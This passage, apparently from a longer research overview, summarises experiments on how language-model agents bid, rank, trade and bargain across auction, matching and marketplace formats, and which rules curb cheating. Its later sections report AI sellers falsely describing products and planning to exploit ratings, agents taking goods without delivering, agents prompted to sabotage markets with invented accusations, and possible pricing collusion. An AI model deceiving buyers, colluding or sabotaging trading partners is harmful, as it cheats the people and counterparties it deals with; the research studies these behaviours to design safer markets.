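| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |

Both formats used the same payment rule, so the improvement came from how the bidding decision was presented. Some sealed bids were $10 or $20 away from the bidder's value, and errors of that size mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

The agents could follow the strategy without stating it. Claude left within $0.27 of its value on average when it wrote that it would stay as long as the price was below its value, and within $0.43 when it didn't write this.

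A practical drawback of the clock auction is the number of decisions it requires. A sealed bid takes one, while a bidder with a value of $49 may have to make nearly 100 in the clock auction, each with a separate call to the model.

### Explaining the rules instead of changing them

If a clock auction is too slow or expensive, a seller can keep the sealed-bid auction and describe it differently. Zhu and colleagues tried different descriptions of the second-price auction and of a school admissions procedure called deferred acceptance.

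In deferred acceptance, each student submits a ranking of schools and applies to the first one on it. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until nobody is rejected. A rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next school, so an honest ranking is a dominant strategy.

The table shows the average distance between bid and value in the auction, and the share of school pairs that agents put in the wrong order. Both are averages over the four models.

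| Text added to the rules | Auction error | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as a tree | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Why honest play is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| "Think one step ahead" | not tested | 7.8% |
| "Think two steps ahead" | not tested | 5.1% |
| "What will the others do?" | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | $3.87 | 9.1% |

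(The quoted prompts are paraphrases.)

The first two texts give the agent a useful fact. In the auction version of the outcome tree, for example, the agent learns that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. The other prompts tell the agent to think more but give it no fact that would settle the question. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these prompts lead an agent to second-guess an honest answer that was already correct. The harm was greatest for Gemma, whose ranking error rose from 2.6% to 12.7% when the prompt told it to think one step ahead. Thinking about rivals might help in a first-price auction, where the best bid depends on them.

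The auction results are less certain than they look from the averages alone. The two improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold when corrected for all 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. The increase in error from the last prompt could be due to chance.

### Better choices without better explanations

The agents wrote a short plan before every bid. Zhu and colleagues searched about 22,000 of these plans for signs that the agent understood the auction, such as a correct statement of the payment rule. The plans were closely linked to behavior. When a plan named a dollar amount, the agent nearly always bid about that much.

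Yet the texts that improved bids did not improve the plans. None of the 600 plans written after the safety explanation repeated its central point. Another prompt asked bidders to consider the worst case for each bid. The share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell only slightly, from $3.24 to $3.07.

The plans do not show everything that happens inside a model, so the better bidders may have understood more than they wrote. But an owner who chose between the two prompts by reading the agent's plans would have picked the worst-case prompt, which had almost no effect, over the safety explanation, which cut the error by more than a third.

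### Do models and people struggle with the same auctions?

Shah and colleagues compared five language models with people across seven auction formats. They measured the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory predicts, as a percentage of the average predicted bid. They had to reconstruct the human figures from the summary statistics of published experiments, so those figures are approximate.

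| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Clock, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
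| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

(Claude and Gemini are the same versions as in the clock experiment, and Llama is Llama-3-8B. A dash means there were too few usable bids. Related values are private values with a shared component.)

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and worse in sealed-bid auctions than in clock auctions. GPT-4o also responded to eBay's and Amazon's closing rules in the same direction as people. Llama, a much smaller model, made large errors in every format and did worse in the second-price auction than in the first-price one.

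The models' errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In a second-price auction with private values, people bid above their value 67% of the time and below it only 6% of the time. When GPT-4o didn't bid its value, it bid too low 81% of the time. When Gemini didn't, it always bid too low. Only Claude usually bid too high, as people do. Overbidding raises the price and underbidding lowers it, so a seller who tested the auction on people could earn less than expected once AI agents replaced them.

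Shah and colleagues also described the sealed second-price auction as if it were a clock auction, telling bidders to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically leave. A similar description makes people bid more truthfully. With the language models, the new description cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's error fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%, but the share of its bids within 2% of its value also fell, from 28% to 7%. Running an actual clock auction therefore seems to help more reliably than describing a sealed auction as one.

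### What stronger models still get wrong

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, bid with almost no error when it knew its own value, so a better auction format could hardly improve its bidding. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy but did not follow the price-by-price procedure in any run, so a format that helps weaker models hindered it.

Zhu and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sealed second-price auction, the models' average error was three cents, and the explanations that had helped older models did not change it.

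One description still caused serious mistakes. It reworded the same payment rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value under the standard description, missed it by $8.70 on average under this one. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a different format, the first-price auction, and concluded that it should bid two-thirds of its value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT models were unaffected.

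Models available in late 2026 probably have little trouble with a clearly described second-price auction. If so, simpler auction formats would matter mainly to owners who use small, cheap models for many decisions. For other owners, an unclear description of the rules is now a bigger risk than a complex format, so a marketplace could test its rule text on the main models before publishing it.

Even GPT-5-mini did poorly in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of that value. Its errors were 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder with the most inflated estimate, so a bidder who ignores this will often overpay, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Many things that agents might buy, such as shares, have a common value.

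### Markets where both sides make offers

Models also do worse in markets with no formula to recall. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment that Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. The experiment used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when two offers meet, as on a stock exchange.

Eleven buyers each had a different maximum price, from $0.75 to $3.25, and 11 sellers had minimum prices over the same range. Supply and demand balance at $2.00 with six trades a round, but no trader knew this. Each of the five rounds had up to 300 turns. Each turn went to a randomly chosen agent, and each agent could trade once per round. Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models.

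| Traders | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, round 1 | Same, round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 1 | Same, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $0.24 | $0.07 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.55 | $0.23 | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.40 | $0.31 | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.56 | 83% | 72% |

Prices moved steadily towards the equilibrium only among agents using GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, and after five rounds they were further from it than prices among people were. Prices among the other two models' agents went up and down without settling. GPT-5.4 agents completed between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average, instead of six.

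The agents lost these trades because most of them improved on the best offer by only one cent at a time. This keeps as much profit as possible for the agent but closes the gap between buyers and sellers very slowly. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, it takes about 100 such steps to bring them together, a third of the turns in a round. Gemini would accept an offer when the gap was about $0.50. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and the round often ended first.

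The zero-intelligence traders of the 1993 experiment did nearly as well as people in this kind of market. They did not aim for a profit margin, so they often made offers that someone could accept at once. GPT-5.4 did worse because it pursued profit on each trade and gave too little weight to the risk of not trading at all.

More turns might have let the agents finish, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge. A larger price step might have too, since a gap of $1.00 would close in about ten moves of ten cents each. However, a large step can also keep margins wide, and they did not vary the step size.

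The results also suggest that collusion is hard to identify from prices alone. Prices in the GPT-5.4-mini market averaged $2.33 in the first round and $2.13 in the last, both above the competitive benchmark. The market was symmetrical, so the gap came from how the model behaved as a buyer and as a seller. Its sellers lowered their prices a cent at a time, while nearly 40% of its buyers' bid increases were larger than 25 cents. An investigator who saw only the high prices might suspect the sellers of coordinating, as some language model sellers appear to do in pricing experiments, but the buyers may simply have conceded too easily.

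### Matching without prices

Some markets, such as school admissions, use rankings instead of prices. Hoshino and colleagues compared five matching procedures against free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, five applicants had to pair up with five schools, nurseries or employers. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which makes it easier to gain from a dishonest ranking.

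Hoshino and colleagues first measured how often the matches were stable, meaning that no applicant and school both preferred each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, the rate never exceeded 60%. It was higher when applicants could choose whom to talk to, reaching 99% or 100% in three settings, but was usually below 70%.

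The agents also ranked more honestly than people had in comparable experiments.

| Procedure | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Deferred acceptance with an efficiency correction | No | about 70% | 87% |

The correction in the last row removes some priority claims that block other applicants without helping the person who holds them. It can reward a dishonest ranking, so theory predicts more honesty without it. The models followed this prediction, but people were more honest with the correction. The models also often misrepresented their preferences under a procedure once used in Boston, where schools make final decisions in each round and a rejected applicant may find the next school already full. These misreports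 frequently got them a better place.

Gemini departed from theory under a procedure called top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Honesty is again a dominant strategy, but Gemini was honest only about 70–90% of the time. It was honest more often under the corrected procedure, which does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, probably because top trading cycles is harder to follow.

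Calling the participants job seekers and companies instead of students and schools lowered the rate of honest reporting by about four percentage points and the rate of efficient outcomes by about seven, although the procedures were identical. Most of the effect came from GPT-5.2. The models may associate job markets with strategic behavior.

The agents sometimes named the procedure and its dominant strategy although the prompt had mentioned neither. Some of their honesty was therefore probably learned from economics texts, and a new procedure with the same guarantee might not work as well. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that designers should publish clear accounts of their rules so that future models learn from them.

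### Bargaining and the first offer

When agents bargain, no single strategy is best against every opponent, so the result depends more on the agents' skill. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, the stronger model got its owners better prices than the weaker one did. A second-price auction would narrow that gap, because the runner-up's bid would set the price rather than negotiation, and even a weak agent could play the best strategy by bidding what the item is worth to its owner.

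In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, the customers' agents strongly favored the first offer they received. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering better value.

In a related effect, whichever side moved first in the double auction tended to set the level of the other side's offers. For example, when GPT-5.4 sellers opened the market, the first buyer to respond usually offered the most it could pay, giving up all its profit, even though it could have started lower and raised its offer later.

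A platform could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them all at once, as a batch auction does with orders. It would also have to shuffle the offers, since AI shoppers tend to favor products near the top of a list.

### Rules against cheating

So far, the agents have kept their side of every deal. In many markets, a seller can misdescribe a product or fail to deliver it, so the rules have to make honesty worthwhile.

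In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an online shop in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Each seller chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 on an honestly described high-quality product, $1 on an honestly described low-quality one and $6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality.

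In the first version of the market, only buyers' ratings discouraged lying. In the second, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 for a product advertised as high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. By these figures, a seller who lies under a warrant earns less on average than one who honestly sells high quality once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

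| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely described products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

False descriptions fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better. Ratings predictably fail when a seller is about to leave the market and no longer needs a good reputation, whereas a deposit is still at risk on the seller's last day. When Lei and colleagues questioned sellers in the ratings-only market, every one planned to exploit this weakness in ratings.

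Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. The table shows how many falsely described products they sold.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees, debt crisis | 7.4 to 9.8 | 0.0 and 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

(The first row gives the range across all three messages for the ratings-only market.)

Warrants made little difference when the messages described a price war. Lei and colleagues attribute this to squeezed profit margins, but the platform set the prices, so the price war existed only in the messages. The sellers seem to have responded more to the messages than to their actual payoffs.

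A larger puzzle is that false sales in the ratings-only market were 45.8 in the earlier test, when sellers could not talk to each other, but below 10 with these messages, which were meant to encourage cheating. Letting sellers talk was therefore associated with a bigger drop in deception than adding warrants was. Because the tests used a single model and five runs per condition, the direction of the warrant effect is more credible than its size.

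*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a barter economy. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompt told agents to care only about their own gain. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 programs that always cheated.

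| Rule added to free communication | Average gain per honest agent | Compared with communication alone |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade | 1,556 | +29% |
| Agents can drop partners and find new ones | 1,352 | +12% |
| An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 | +7% |
| None | 1,209 | – |
| Binding contracts with a penalty | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
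| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 | −30% |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

If both sides use the mediator, neither can cheat. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. The reported cheating rate in the remaining trades was 0.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available deterred cheating even when agents traded directly.

In theory, contracts should have worked, because the penalty for breaking one was twice the value of a unit of goods. But agents saw the penalty as a risk to themselves and often refused to sign. They completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. An agent had to give something up to punish a cheat or file a complaint, while everyone shared the benefit. The more successful rules either prevented cheating or required very little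 of its victims. Lei and colleagues' warrants are also preventive, since the seller puts up the money before the sale.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language model agents instructed to wreck the mediated market. The most damaging version mentioned real trades to win an agent's trust, then invented bad motives for its partners that the agent could not check. Honest agents' gains fell by 13.3%, but the market kept working.

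However, Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The first and crudest set of saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14%, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. The mediator's 15% advantage over letting agents change partners could therefore disappear in a second run. The 43% loss when agents could pay to punish each other is harder to explain by chance.
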